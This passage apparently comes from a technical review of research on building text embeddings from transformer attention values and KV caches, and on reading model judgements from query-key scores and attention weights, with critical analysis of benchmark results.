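The strongest claim for values comes from Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-based Embeddings*, who argue that values represent the meaning of a sentence better than residual states do. They start from truth-conditional semantics, a theory they take from the philosopher Donald Davidson, in which the meaning of a sentence consists of the conditions under which it is true. If $X$ is the set of possible contexts, a sentence $s$ has the truth set

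$$T(s) = \{x \in X : s \text{ is true in } x\}.$$

"The lab key is in my pocket" is true in every context where the key is in the speaker's pocket. "I can open the lab door" has a different truth set, because it also depends on whether the key fits and whether the speaker is allowed to enter.

Nobody can list all contexts, so Zhang and colleagues substitute the texts that might follow the sentence. They assume that each continuation corresponds to one truth condition and that its probability is proportional to that condition's weight. The best representation of a sentence would then best capture which continuations are likely, and they hypothesize that pooled values do this better than pooled residual states.

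The assumption is doubtful, since a question has likely continuations but no truth conditions. "The film was superb" and "The film was awful" can hardly both be true of the same film, yet remarks about the acting are likely after either. The argument also gives no particular reason to prefer values over keys or residual states. Earlier tokens affect the continuation through both their keys and their values, and the model computes both from residual states.

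Zhang and colleagues object to residual states because training shapes the final one to predict the next word. Their example is a pair of sentences that end "the CEO said the deal was done" and "the surgeon said the procedure was done". Just before "done", the model predicts much the same words in both, so the two states may be close although the sentences are about different things. This is plausible for the last token in the last layer, but less clear for averages over all tokens in earlier layers, which are the main baseline in their experiments.

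To test the hypothesis, they cut long documents in two at a random point in the middle half. For each layer, they averaged the values, or the residual states, over the tokens of each part, then used the first part's average to search for the matching second part among all the others. Matching with values improved steadily with depth and worked better than matching with residual states in the deeper layers. Residual states did better only in the earliest layers. However, two parts of one document share names and vocabulary, so a method can match them by topic without capturing what is likely to come next.

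A second test measured how well each kind of vector predicts individual later words. The last residual state was better at predicting the next word, and weighted values were better at predicting words two or three places further on. But the weights came from queries at those later positions, so, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge, they are not available to anyone who has only the original text.

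### Value Aggregation on 14 tasks

The method itself is simple. For each token $n$ and layer $l$, it joins the values of all heads into one vector $v_n^l$. It then averages over the $N$ tokens of the text and over a chosen set of layers $S$:

$$V = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{l \in S} \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} v_n^l.$$

Zhang and colleagues call this Value Aggregation. It needs no training, no special prompt and only one run of the model.

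To choose $S$, they scored each layer separately on development data, mostly other splits of the benchmark datasets. They kept the layers that did well on retrieval, the hardest type of task, and dropped those that repeatedly did badly on other tasks. The selected layers were 20 to 27 of LLaMA-2 7B and 26, 27, 29, 30 and 31 of Qwen-3 8B. The residual baseline used the same layers, which might have favoured values. But the choice of layers matters little, since with all layers included, values on LLaMA-2 still average 50.07 and residual states 31.25.

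The 14 test tasks are:

- **Clustering:** grouping biology papers, medical papers and newsgroup posts by subject
- **Retrieval:** finding documents in SciFact (scientific claims), NFCorpus (medical searches) and ArguAna (arguments)
- **Similarity:** matching human ratings of how close two sentences are in meaning, on three datasets
- **Classification:** sorting banking queries by intent and tweets by emotion, and recognising duplicate questions
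- **Reranking:** ordering candidates on Stack Overflow questions and scientific papers

Each task has its own measure on a scale up to 100, and the table gives averages over all 14 tasks. PromptEOL, one of the baselines, prompts the model to give the text's meaning in one word and reads the last token's residual state. MetaEOL does this with eight prompts and averages the results, so it needs eight runs.

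| Method | Vectors read | LLaMA-2 7B | Qwen-3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last token | Residual state, last layer | 33.05 | 23.93 |
| Average weighted by position | Residual states, last layer | 40.46 | 28.03 |
| Pooled residual states | Residual states, selected layers | 33.14 | 32.93 |
| Value Aggregation | Values, same layers | 52.25 | 51.59 |
| PromptEOL | Last token's residual state | 43.55 | 41.77 |
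| MetaEOL | The same, with eight prompts | 50.83 | 52.72 |

Pooled values beat every method that doesn't use a prompt by a wide margin. They also beat MetaEOL on LLaMA-2, but not on Qwen-3. The Qwen-3 result is still impressive because the pooled vector has only 1,024 numbers, compared with 4,096 for the residual states. The vector is smaller because Qwen-3's query heads share values.

Values from only the first fifth of LLaMA-2's layers score 42.40 on average, more than any of the prompt-free residual baselines. These vectors are still close to the individual words, so a good part of the benchmark apparently requires little understanding of context.

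### Why pooled residual states score so badly

A layer's values are a linear function of its normalised residual states, so the states contain all the information in the values. The 19-point gap between values and residual states must therefore come from how the comparison treats the two kinds of vector, and it is not strong evidence about where the model keeps meaning.

The SciFact task is to find the abstract that bears on a short scientific claim. Pooled residual states from LLaMA-2 score 0.26 out of 100, and values score 54.58. This task contributes almost 4 of the 19 points. Averaging the same model's last-layer states, with more weight on later tokens, gives 38.89. *KV-Embedding* (Tang and Yang, 2026) reports scores of 3.6, 12.0 and 23.7 for unweighted averages of last-layer states in three other models. Those scores are poor, but the near-zero score from LLaMA-2's pooled residual states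 suggests that something specific goes wrong in the middle layers.

The length of the first token's state is a likely cause. In the middle layers of LLaMA-2, this state is many times longer than the others and nearly the same for every text. Suppose it is (100, 0, 0), and each later token has the state (0, 1, 0) if it is about vaccines and (0, 0, 1) if it is about glaciers. Averages point in the same direction as sums, so sums are enough for comparing cosine similarities:

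| Text | Sum of states | Similarity to the query |
|---|---|---|
| Query, 10 tokens on vaccines | (100, 10, 0) | |
| Abstract, 200 tokens on vaccines | (100, 200, 0) | 0.53 |
| Abstract, 50 tokens on glaciers | (100, 0, 50) | 0.89 |

The irrelevant abstract has the higher similarity because it is short, like the query. If every state is first rescaled to length 1, the similarities become 1.00 for the vaccine abstract and 0.00 for the irrelevant one. A real model's values benefit from such rescaling because the model normalises each state before computing the value.

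Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits their results. Residual states fail on SciFact and NFCorpus (1.52), where short queries have to match much longer documents. On ArguAna, where the query and document are both full arguments of similar length, residual states score 47.51, higher than the values' score of 45.76.

The size of the values' lead also depends on the type of task. To classify banking queries and emotions, the benchmark fits a logistic regression to labelled examples, and a fitted classifier can ignore a large irrelevant component. On LLaMA-2, values lead by 9.7 points on banking queries and 0.9 on emotions. They lead by an average of 21.4 points on the other 12 tasks, which depend on the distances between unadjusted vectors. Much of the advantage therefore seems to lie in the geometry of the values, consistent with the earlier point that cosine similarity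 depends on the choice of coordinates.

The obvious control is to pool *normalised* residual states from the same layers, but neither the main experiments nor the appendices include it. The closest comparison is with pooled queries and keys, which the model also computes from normalised states. On LLaMA-2, queries average 37.10 and keys 37.08, about 4 points above the raw residual states, while values from the same half of the layers average 50.94. Normalisation alone is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between values and raw residual states. Keys score only 0.93 on SciFact, perhaps because they share a large component that normalisation does not remove. A fair residual baseline might also have to subtract the average state.

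### Other ways to read the residual state

Better readings of the residual state also narrow the gap. In *ReverseEOL*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) ran PromptEOL on LLaMA-2 7B and scored 46.64 on SciFact, whereas Zhang and colleagues report 27.16 for the same method and model. The choice of layer may explain part of the difference, since Lin and colleagues read layer 27 and found the last layer consistently a poor choice in their tests.

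Their own method runs the model twice, the second time with the words of the text in reverse order, and averages the two residual states of the last token. Reversal gives each word access to the context that the causal mask otherwise hides from it. The two papers share 11 tasks outside sentence similarity, for which Lin and colleagues used a different evaluation procedure. Averaging the published scores over those 11 gives:

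| Method on LLaMA-2 7B | Reported by | Average of 11 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| PromptEOL | Zhang and colleagues | 34.6 |
| PromptEOL | Lin and colleagues | 43.1 |
| Value Aggregation | Zhang and colleagues | 48.3 |
| ReverseEOL | Lin and colleagues | 49.5 |

The set-ups differ in other details, so a one-point difference is not meaningful. But residual states can evidently match pooled values with a good readout method. Values have the practical advantage of needing one run of the model and no prompt.

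Fine-tuning removes most of the remaining gap between values and residual states. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA-2 on about a million examples to give related texts similar embeddings, once using pooled values as the embedding and once using averaged last-layer residual states. Values then averaged 62.14 and residual states 61.28. On Qwen-3, residual states scored higher, 61.42 to 60.79. It is simpler to suppose that both already contained the relevant information, and that training made it easier to compare by cosine similarity, than that training created it in the residual states.

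### When pooled values become attention outputs

Value Aggregation gives every token the same weight. In a variant, Zhang and colleagues weight tokens by the last token's attention. In a model where every query head has its own values, the result equals the last token's head outputs, averaged over layers. Without a prompt, this variant scores only 32.27 on LLaMA-2, since the last token attends to whatever helps predict the next word. The PromptEOL prompt raises the score to 51.98, and a new prompt, FutureEOL, which has the model forecast what follows the sentence, raises it to 54.69.

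The aligned variant also applies the output matrix, so that for the last token $N$ in layer $l$ it reads

$$a_N^l = \sum_{h} \Big( \sum_{j \le N} \alpha_{Nj}^{l,h}\, v_j^{l,h} \Big) W_O^{l,h},$$

where $h$ runs over the heads and $\alpha$ stands for the attention weights. This is the complete update that the attention block adds to the last token's residual state. With FutureEOL it averages 54.98 on LLaMA-2 and 56.84 on Qwen-3. These are the paper's best results without fine-tuning, and clearly above MetaEOL.

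These results depend on the attention weights as well as the values. The weights depend on the last token's query and on the keys of the whole text. Because of the causal mask, the prompt's closing words, "in one word", cannot change the values of the sentence before them. They act mainly through the query, which selects what the last token receives. An attention output can therefore succeed because the attention weights favor the right words, even if averaging the values would obscure their contribution.

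The contribution of $W_O$ is also hard to isolate. Adding it raises the score by only 0.3 points on LLaMA-2 with FutureEOL, and by 11 on Qwen-3. But on Qwen-3, the unaligned version first averages the attention weights across query heads that share values, while the aligned version keeps each head's own weights and produces 4,096 numbers instead of 1,024. Any of these changes could account for the gain.

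### Keys and values averaged together

Xing, Li and colleagues (2026) report a much less favourable result for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct in *Beyond Speedup*. They joined each key to its value and averaged over tokens, heads and layers to get a vector of 256 numbers. They compared this vector with Google's dedicated embedding model on four classification tasks, and an appendix adds results for residual states and random vectors.

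| Task | Keys and values | Residual states | Random vectors | Dedicated model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon reviews: counterfactual or not | 0.3530 | 0.3530 | 0.5224 | 0.8820 |
| DBpedia: type of entity | 0.5937 | 0.5937 | 0.0716 | 0.9476 |
| Financial news: sentiment | 0.6254 | 0.6254 | 0.3274 | 0.8864 |
| Tweets: topic | 0.3714 | 0.3714 | 0.1591 | 0.7111 |

The DBpedia result shows that the pooled cache contains information about subject matter. The sentiment result is less convincing, because about 60% of the sentences in that dataset are labeled "neutral", so a classifier that always answered "neutral" would score about as well as the cache. On the Amazon task, the cache does worse than random vectors.

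Xing and colleagues probably lost a lot of information by averaging across heads and layers. Each head has its own arbitrary coordinates, so the first number of one head's value has no particular relation to the first number of another's. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers with 8 key-value heads each, so the average combines 256 such vectors into a single vector of 128 dimensions. On LLaMA-2, Zhang and colleagues averaged over only eight layers and kept the heads separate, which left 4,096 numbers in which to tell contributions apart. Xing and colleagues also mixed in keys, which were much weaker than values in Zhang and colleagues' study. The two papers share no task, so we can't tell from their scores how much each choice matters.

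The accuracies in the column for residual states are suspect. Xing and colleagues describe them as "close to" those of the cache, but all four are identical to the cache's to four decimal places. Two different sets of vectors might classify the same number of texts correctly in one dataset by chance, but this is very unlikely to happen in all four. Perhaps someone copied the wrong numbers into the table, or the evaluation read the same vectors twice or saved the same results twice. According to the instructions with the code, posted under the account name cmd2001, users should run the baselines under "different suffix names". A wrong name could have caused the duplication, but there is no direct evidence that this happened.

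Xing and colleagues presented the paper at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026 and have not posted a revised preprint since the original of 28 January 2026. Until they correct or explain the figures, the appendix does not support their conclusion that the cache and residual states work equally well as embeddings. The comparison with the dedicated model does not depend on that column, and neither do the paper's main applications, which use the cache to score correctness and difficulty.

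### KV-Embedding

Tang and Yang's method changes which tokens can attend to which and then reads residual states as usual, so despite its name, it does not produce an embedding made of keys and values.

The method addresses a weakness of averaging over tokens. In "the bank of the river", the causal mask prevents the vectors for "bank" from reflecting "river", so an average includes an ambiguous "bank". At selected layers, Tang and Yang therefore copy the last token's key and value in every head and insert them before the first token. Every token can then attend to a vector computed from the whole text. Tang and Yang also add 1 to the copy's score before the softmax so that it receives more attention. They prompt the model to compress the text into one word, and form the final embedding by combining the last token's residual state in the last layer with the average over all tokens.

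Tang and Yang select the layers whose residual states vary along few independent directions, which they interpret as a sign of compressed meaning. In Mistral 7B, these are layers 13 to 19. The choice matters little for that model, since copying in the last third of the layers instead lowers the average only from 0.534 to 0.527.

The copying itself makes a large difference across the seven task categories:

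| Model | Without copying | With copying | Best other method tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 0.410 | 0.494 | 0.448 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.450 | 0.534 | 0.501 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.451 | 0.527 | 0.503 |

Since the prompt and the pooling stay the same, the gain must come from the copied pair. This is good evidence that the last token's key and value together carry information that other tokens can use. Tang and Yang always moved the two together, so we can't tell which matters more. They also did not try inserting a different vector for comparison.

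In a more direct test, reported in an appendix, Tang and Yang joined the keys and values of all heads in Mistral's last layer and trained a logistic regression on 1,000 texts to predict sentiment, which is an evaluation. The table gives its accuracy on 500 other texts.

| Texts | First token | Middle token | Last token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two classes | 51.4% | 73.0% | 85.2% |
| Tweets, three classes | 45.2% | 52.6% | 60.8% |

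Accuracy on film reviews is close to chance at the first token, as the causal mask implies, and rises as more of the text becomes available. So a review's sentiment can be decoded from the cached vectors of a single token. The test doesn't compare these vectors with the residual state, or separate keys from values. Elsewhere in the paper, PromptEOL reaches 86.4% on film reviews and 65.5% on tweets using the residual state of the same model's last token, but with a prompt and a different procedure. Tang and Yang also didn't report how well counting positive and negative words would do.

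### Similar topics and opposite judgements

Relevance is a semantic evaluation, so success at retrieval is evidence that pooled values can support one kind of judgement. But relevance in these benchmarks mostly means sharing a topic. In SciFact, an abstract that refutes a claim counts as a correct answer, just like one that supports it. In ArguAna, the correct answer to an argument is a counter-argument. A method does well on these tasks by placing texts close together even when they reach opposite conclusions.

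Only one of the 14 tasks in Zhang and colleagues' study concerns an attitude, the classification of tweets by emotion. Truth and quality do not appear at all. The results for emotion on LLaMA-2 7B differ from the overall ranking:

| Reading | Vectors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Pooled keys | Keys | 36.24 |
| Pooled residual states | Residual states | 38.93 |
| Value Aggregation | Values | 39.85 |
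| Value Aggregation with the PromptEOL prompt | Values | 44.46 |
| PromptEOL, as run by Zhang and colleagues | Last token's residual state | 47.13 |
| ReverseEOL | Last token's residual states, two runs | 53.53 |
| Weighted values with FutureEOL | Last token's head outputs | 53.86 |

Values and residual states score almost the same when pooled in the same way, including in Qwen-3 (35.65 to 34.62). Asking the model to summarise the text and reading the last token helps far more than switching from states to values. This suggests emotional tone is easier to read where the model has combined the whole text into one vector.

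Model size also has surprisingly little effect on the emotion score. With values from all layers, it rises only from 33.39 to 34.67 between the Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 14 billion parameters, while the SciFact score rises from 40.11 to 58.05. Larger models are presumably no worse at recognising anger or joy, so an unweighted average of their values must be a poor way to extract that information.

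The closest test of quality is a summarisation task in Tang and Yang's experiments, which checks whether similarity between embeddings agrees with human ratings of machine-written summaries. For every method they tried, including KV-Embedding, the correlation was between 0.19 and 0.31, so similarity is a weak measure of quality. The result isn't direct evidence about attention values, because all these embeddings consist of residual states.

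Vectors that do poorly on a similarity task may still contain the evaluation. Sentiment may be too small a component to affect cosine similarity much, as in the earlier example of two reviews of similar length. A trained probe can still find it, as the 85.2% result on film reviews suggests.

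## The match between queries and keys as a verdict

Pooling leaves out the queries, which an attention head compares with the keys for every new token. In some prompts, the result of this comparison amounts to a choice. Suppose a prompt contains a question and four possible answers, and the model has to reply with a letter. If the final token's query in some head has a larger dot product with the right answer's key than with the other answers' keys, anyone who can see the vectors can read the right answer from that head, even if the model replies with a different letter.

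### The QK-score

Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues (2024), in *Listening to the Wise Few*, turned this idea into a measurement. Let $N$ be the last token of the prompt and $t_i$ the line break after option $i$. In a given head, the QK-score of option $i$ is

$$S_i = q_N \cdot k_{t_i},$$

with both vectors taken before the rotary encoding. The line break follows the option's text, so its key can reflect the whole option. Averaging the scores over all tokens of an option worked poorly.

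The procedure has four steps:

1. Run the model on multiple-choice questions with known answers.
2. In every head, compute the score of each option and count the highest-scoring option as that head's answer.
3. Keep the head that gets the most questions right.
4. For a new question, run the model once and take the option with the highest score in that head.

Nobody trains any weights, but the third step does use labels. In Llama 3.1 8B, they pick out one head from 1,024.

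In an invented example, a prompt lists "Mars" and "Jupiter" on separate lines and then asks either which is larger or which is smaller. The line break after "Mars" has the key (2, −1), and the one after "Jupiter" has the key (2, 1).

| Question | Query | Score of Mars | Score of Jupiter | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which is larger? | (1, 1) | 1 | 3 | Jupiter |
| Which is smaller? | (1, −1) | 3 | 1 | Mars |

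The options come before the question, so their keys are the same in both rows and only the query changes the verdict. The gap between two options' scores is $q_N \cdot (k_B - k_A)$. This is a linear probe on the difference between the two keys, and the model computes a new probe direction for each question. Anything the two keys share cancels, as it does in the softmax.

Suppose these two numbers form one of the fastest rotary pairs, and the line breaks are six and four tokens before the end of the prompt. After rotation, the scores for "Which is larger?" are about 1.8 for Mars and −1.2 for Jupiter. The choice has flipped only because of the options' positions, which is why the QK-score leaves the rotation out. But the model's softmax uses the rotated vectors, so the option with the highest QK-score may not receive the most attention.

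### Gains over the model's stated answers

The experiments cover 24 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters and four datasets: MMLU (exam questions), CosmosQA (reading comprehension), HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) and HaluDialogue (choosing a suitable reply). Tulchinskii and colleagues took about 10,000 questions from each dataset, used 5% of them to choose a head and tested that head on the rest. They added "None of the above" and "I don't know" to the four real options of every question, though neither was correct for any question. The model's stated answer is the letter it gives the highest probability. The table shows accuracy in percent for Llama 3.1 8B.

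| Reading | Solved examples in prompt | MMLU | CosmosQA | HellaSwag | HaluDialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated answer | 0 | 59.0 | 80.6 | 38.8 | 51.2 |
| Stated answer, corrected for letter preferences | 0 | 62.4 | 84.7 | 63.0 | 58.3 |
| Attention weight in one head | 0 | 62.7 | 84.2 | 59.5 | 56.6 |
| QK-score in one head | 0 | 63.4 | 84.0 | 63.4 | 57.0 |
| Stated answer | 5 | 63.7 | 86.1 | 63.6 | 61.3 |
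| QK-score in one head | 5 | 62.0 | 85.4 | 64.9 | 67.0 |

Without solved examples, a single head is more accurate than the model's stated answer on all four datasets, by almost 25 points on HellaSwag. So is PriDe (second row), an existing method that estimates how strongly a model favours each letter and removes that preference. PriDe doesn't use queries or keys, yet it achieves nearly the same gain on HellaSwag. Much of the head's advantage for this model therefore comes from avoiding the model's preference for certain letters. PriDe isn't dependable, however. On Llama 2 7B, it lowered accuracy on HaluDialogue from 21.1% to 3.0%, while the QK-score reached 37.1%.

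The largest gain in the paper is 49.8 points, for Llama 3.1 70B on HaluDialogue. The model's stated answers were right only 18.9% of the time, close to the 16.7% expected from random guessing among six options. The prompt had mostly failed to get an answer out of the model, so the gain is due as much to the prompt as to the head. In other cases the QK-score has no advantage. Llama 3 70B did slightly better with stated answers on MMLU and HellaSwag, and so did Llama 2 7B on three of the four datasets after fine-tuning on each. Cloze prompting, which scores the text of each option instead of its letter, reached 52% on a four-option version of HellaSwag, compared with 38% for the QK-score.

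The selection step picks a head for how well its choices match the correct answers, not the model's answers, so it doesn't show that the head's choice is the answer the model "really" arrived at. In a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, the head was right and the stated answer wrong on 8.0% of MMLU questions, and the reverse happened on 6.1%. Later layers sometimes lose a correct choice and sometimes correct a wrong one.

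In the same model, an artefact can look like a judgement. All 28 heads in the first layer select option A on every question, which the paper interprets as a preference for position. A simpler explanation is that every option ends in the same token. Identical tokens have identical unrotated keys in the first layer, so all the options tie, and a program that returns the first maximum will return A.

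### Heads that work on several tasks

The researchers call the successful heads select-and-copy heads. In their account, the match between query and key selects an option, and the value carries information about that option to the final token. When they set the outputs of these heads to zero in Llama 3.1 8B, its accuracy fell close to chance. Removing the same number of random heads did less damage, though in two fine-tuned models it was sometimes about as harmful.

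In Llama 3.1 8B, 17 heads rank in the top 5% on all four datasets, all in layers 14 to 19 (counting from zero). Each set of keys in this model serves four consecutive query heads, and 11 of the 17 share their keys with another head on the list, a pattern the paper doesn't discuss. The list includes all four heads of one group, heads 20 to 23 in layer 14. This suggests that heads rank highly partly because of their keys, although query heads trained with the same keys may also become similar.

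To test whether heads transfer, the researchers chose some using synthetic questions that only ask which option repeats a given word. Averaging the scores of those heads gave 61.7% on MMLU and 83.1% on CosmosQA, close to the results with heads chosen on the datasets themselves. On HellaSwag, they reached 49.1%, compared with 63.4% for heads chosen on that dataset, and on HaluDialogue the advantage over stated answers disappeared. The heads seem to transfer well to questions with short factual answers and less well to judgements about which continuation fits. Language matters little, at least for the synthetic task, where the 20 best heads scored at least 98.5% in English, Italian, French and Russian.

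The researchers also ranked heads without using labels. They multiplied each head's average attention to the options' line breaks by the share of questions on which it favoured an option other than its most frequent choice. A head that ignores the options, or always picks the same letter, gets a low score. In three models, the top head by this measure was also accurate on all four datasets, but some other high-scoring heads in Llama 3.1 8B performed badly.

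### Logical validity

Tulchinskii, Voznyuk and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Logical Consistency in Transformers via Query-Key Alignment*, applied the score to a different judgement, whether a statement follows from a set of premises. A typical prompt gives rules about invented categories ("Each rompus is a wumpus") and then a statement such as "Polly is opaque". This time there is a single key, at the end of the statement, and two queries, one from the token "true" and one from the token "false". The verdict depends on the sign of

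$$S_{\text{true}} - S_{\text{false}} = (q_{\text{true}} - q_{\text{false}}) \cdot k_s,$$

where $k_s$ is the statement's key. If the two queries were the same in every prompt, this would be an ordinary linear probe on the key, and the key would have to contain the verdict. Beyond the first layer, though, the tokens "true" and "false" have received information from the premises and the statement, so the evaluation could also sit in the queries.

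For each setting, the researchers chose the best head on 600 examples, half of them true, and tested it on at least 2,700 others. They varied the number of reasoning steps and, for one-step problems, the number of irrelevant premises. The table shows accuracy in percent on problems that need only the rule modus ponens (if A implies B, and A holds, then B holds).

| Model | Reading | 1 step | 5 steps | 1 irrelevant premise | 5 irrelevant premises |
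|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Stated answer | 98.4 | 87.8 | 96.3 | 66.7 |
| | QK-score | 98.8 | 86.8 | 95.3 | 77.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Stated answer | 98.7 | 63.0 | 96.0 | 78.4 |
| | QK-score | 98.2 | 84.2 | 94.5 | 85.4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B Instruct | Stated answer | 99.9 | 85.0 | 99.9 | 75.2 |
| | QK-score | 100.0 | 99.2 | 100.0 | 94.3 |

On easy problems, the best head's QK-score and the model's stated answer are about equally accurate. Irrelevant premises lower the accuracy of the stated answer much more than that of the QK-score. Longer chains of reasoning have the same effect in two of the three models, but not in Llama 3.1 8B. However, when problems mixed six rules of inference, the QK-score was more accurate in that model too. At five steps, it was right 70.5% of the time, compared with 57.3% for the stated answer.

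Some of the paper's other figures are unreliable. For Qwen2.5 1.5B, the same ten numbers appear under reasoning steps and under irrelevant premises, and the stated-answer results of Llama 3 8B repeat in the same way. At least one copy in each pair must be a mistake.

Transfer is much weaker here than for multiple choice. The researchers took heads chosen on the invented categories and tried them on two other collections of logic problems. On the first, PARARULE Plus, one head of Qwen2.5 1.5B scored 71% to 80%, while the model's stated answers scored 62% to 65%. On the simplest problems in the second collection, where the answers are "yes" or "no", the same head scored 24%. That is far below chance, so the head still separates valid from invalid conclusions but ranks them in reverse. Swapping its answers would give 76%. A head of the DeepSeek model also ranked conclusions in reverse on PARARULE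 Plus. Anyone who moves a head to a new task therefore needs at least a few labelled examples to check whether its ranking is reversed.

Tulchinskii and colleagues estimate that choosing a head for logic takes about 400 or more labels. The examples must also be balanced, because otherwise the selection may favour heads that respond to the wording rather than the logic. To prevent this, the researchers paired every statement with its negation.

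### What the keys contribute

In the Mars and Jupiter example, the keys did not contain the verdict. An early Google DeepMind study, *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?* (Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues, 2023), found much the same in a real model. It examined how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, answers MMLU questions, and identified a group of "correct letter heads" whose final-token query attends to the label of the right option, such as the "B" in "(B)".

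Each option's label comes before its text. Because of the causal mask, the key at the label "B" can't depend on what option B says, so it can hardly mark B as correct. At most it could reflect whether option A already looked right.

The researchers collected the keys of the four labels and the final query for 1,024 questions. They split each vector into its average over the dataset and a deviation from that average, $q = \bar q + q'$ and $k = \bar k + k'$, so that

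$$q \cdot k = \bar q \cdot \bar k + q' \cdot \bar k + \bar q \cdot k' + q' \cdot k'.$$

The first two products are the same for all four labels, so they cannot favour any of them. The third, $\bar q \cdot k'$, compares individual keys with the average query, which is the same for every question. It would single out the right option if correct labels had keys that matched this query. In every correct letter head, however, it contained no useful information about the answer, and only the product of the two deviations identified the correct letter.

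In the invented example, the average key is (2, 0) and the average query is (1, 0), so the third product is 0 for both planets. The fourth product is −1 for Mars and 1 for Jupiter when the question asks for the larger planet, and the signs swap when it asks for the smaller one.

An uninformative third product rules out a sign of correctness in the keys only along the direction of the average query, so a probe could still find one along another direction. But the deviations of the keys in the most influential head form four tight clusters, one for each label, and Lieberum and colleagues suspect that the keys are the same whichever answer is right. The queries form four looser clusters, each pointing the same way as the matching keys.

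So what do these keys encode? Three dimensions captured about 65% to 80% of the variation in keys and queries, and the heads worked as well with these three as with all 128. The researchers then changed the prompts to see what the three dimensions respond to:

- Replacing the line breaks with full stops or semicolons made no significant difference.
- With random capitals such as O, E, B and P as labels, the compressed vectors recovered only a third to a half of the loss.
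- With the numbers 1 to 4, the heads contributed nothing, and the model itself did badly.

The keys seem to encode an option's position in the list, mixed with something specific to the letters A to D. The query carries the information about which position is correct. Other heads, mostly in earlier layers, attend from the final token to the text of the correct option and add information to the final token's residual state. The correct letter heads then compute their queries from that state.

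A high QK-score is therefore possible even when the keys contain no judgement. A probe on the label keys in Chinchilla would learn to distinguish the labels A and B, but not whether an answer is correct. The line-break keys in *Listening to the Wise Few* might contain more, because they come after both the question and the option's text, so the model could already have compared the two. Scoring the same keys with the head's average query would test this. If accuracy stayed high, the keys would contain the verdict, and if it fell to chance, the query would be essential. The KV cache doesn't include queries, so someone who has only a stored cache can't compute a QK-score.

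### Ranking documents by the attention they receive

Relevance is a natural judgement to read from this match, because it is a relation between a question and a text. Search engines often fetch a rough list of candidates with a fast method and then use a language model to reorder it. The usual approach has the model write out the new order. Chen, Jiménez Gutiérrez and Su (2024), in *Attention in Large Language Models Yields Efficient Zero-Shot Re-Rankers*, read it from the attention weights instead. They put all the documents in one prompt with the question at the end, and gave each document $D$ the score

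$$r(D) = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{\text{heads}} \sum_{i \in Q} \sum_{j \in D} a_{ij},$$

where $Q$ is the set of tokens in the question and the first sum covers every head in every layer.

Unlike the QK-score, attention weights include the rotation and sum to 1 across all tokens. The raw scores are badly biased: documents at the start and end of the prompt get extra attention, as do titles, names and punctuation. To correct for this, the researchers run the model again with "N/A" in place of the question and subtract the second set of scores from the first. Suppose the first document gets 0.30 of the attention with the real question and 0.25 with "N/A", while a document in the middle gets 0.20 and 0.08. The differences are 0.05 and 0.12, so the middle document now ranks higher. Because the documents precede the question, their keys are identical in both runs, and the subtraction isolates the effect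 of changing the query. This order also lets the second run reuse the cache, so it takes little compute.

The correction raised Llama 3.1 8B's score from 71.3 to 76.1 on SciFact and from 28.8 to 38.1 on financial questions. Scores run to 100 and are higher when relevant documents appear near the top of the first ten. Over 11 collections, the method averaged 49.1, compared with 48.6 when the same model wrote out its ranking and 40.1 for the original keyword search. The method needed no labels and took less than half as long as having the model write out its ranking.

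Here too, a relevant document may refute the claim. For the false claim that Krzysztof Kieślowski directed *Night of the Living Dead*, the method's top-ranked passage was the one that names the true director, George Romero. On FEVER, a fact-checking dataset, the method beat written rankings by 26 points for claims that the evidence contradicts and by 9 points for claims that it supports. Refuting passages tend to share fewer words with the claim, so the larger lead on contradicted claims is good evidence that the match depends on more than shared vocabulary. However, Chen and colleagues blame shared words for weak results on a dataset about entities, and *ReAttn* (2026) lists this lexical bias and a concentration of the signal as the approach's two main faults.

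Later work improved the ranking by using fewer heads. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, kept the 16 heads that gave relevant documents the most attention on 128 labelled questions, with the same "N/A" correction. On Llama 3.1 8B, with the documents in random order, these heads scored 47.5, compared with 42.8 for all heads together and 37.5 for random heads. The choice of heads was stable across three separate sets of 128 questions, which shared at least 51 of their top 64 heads. Heads chosen on 70 questions about long chat histories also worked on the same search tasks, scoring 47.1.

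A head can attend strongly to the relevant document and almost as strongly to a misleading one. Tran, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Retrieval Heads for Improved Attention-Based Reranking*, therefore rated each head by

$$\frac{\exp(s^+/\tau)}{\exp(s^+/\tau) + \sum_{m} \exp(s^-_m/\tau)},$$

where $s^+$ is the head's attention to the relevant document, $s^-_m$ its attention to irrelevant document $m$, and $\tau$ a constant that controls how sharply small differences count. A head that gives the two kinds of document 0.30 and 0.29 now ranks below one that gives them 0.10 and 0.01. With 1,000 labelled questions, each with 49 hard distractors, they chose eight heads per model. The table gives averages over 15 search tasks, for which the initial ranking scored 49.1.

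| Model | All heads | Query-focused heads | Contrastive heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 47.9 | 48.9 | 50.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.2 | 51.3 | 52.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 49.2 | 48.6 | 52.4 |
| Granite 3.2 8B | 49.1 | 50.0 | 51.0 |

The eight contrastive heads beat the full set in all four models, but they improve on the initial ranking by only 1.8 to 3.3 points. That ranking came from a good embedding model, which is much harder to beat than keyword search. On duplicate questions from Quora, the embedding model scored 86.7, and none of the attention methods matched it. The best heads are in the middle layers, and Tran and colleagues could delete the last half of the network with almost no loss of accuracy, so the relevance judgement is available well before the model produces any output.

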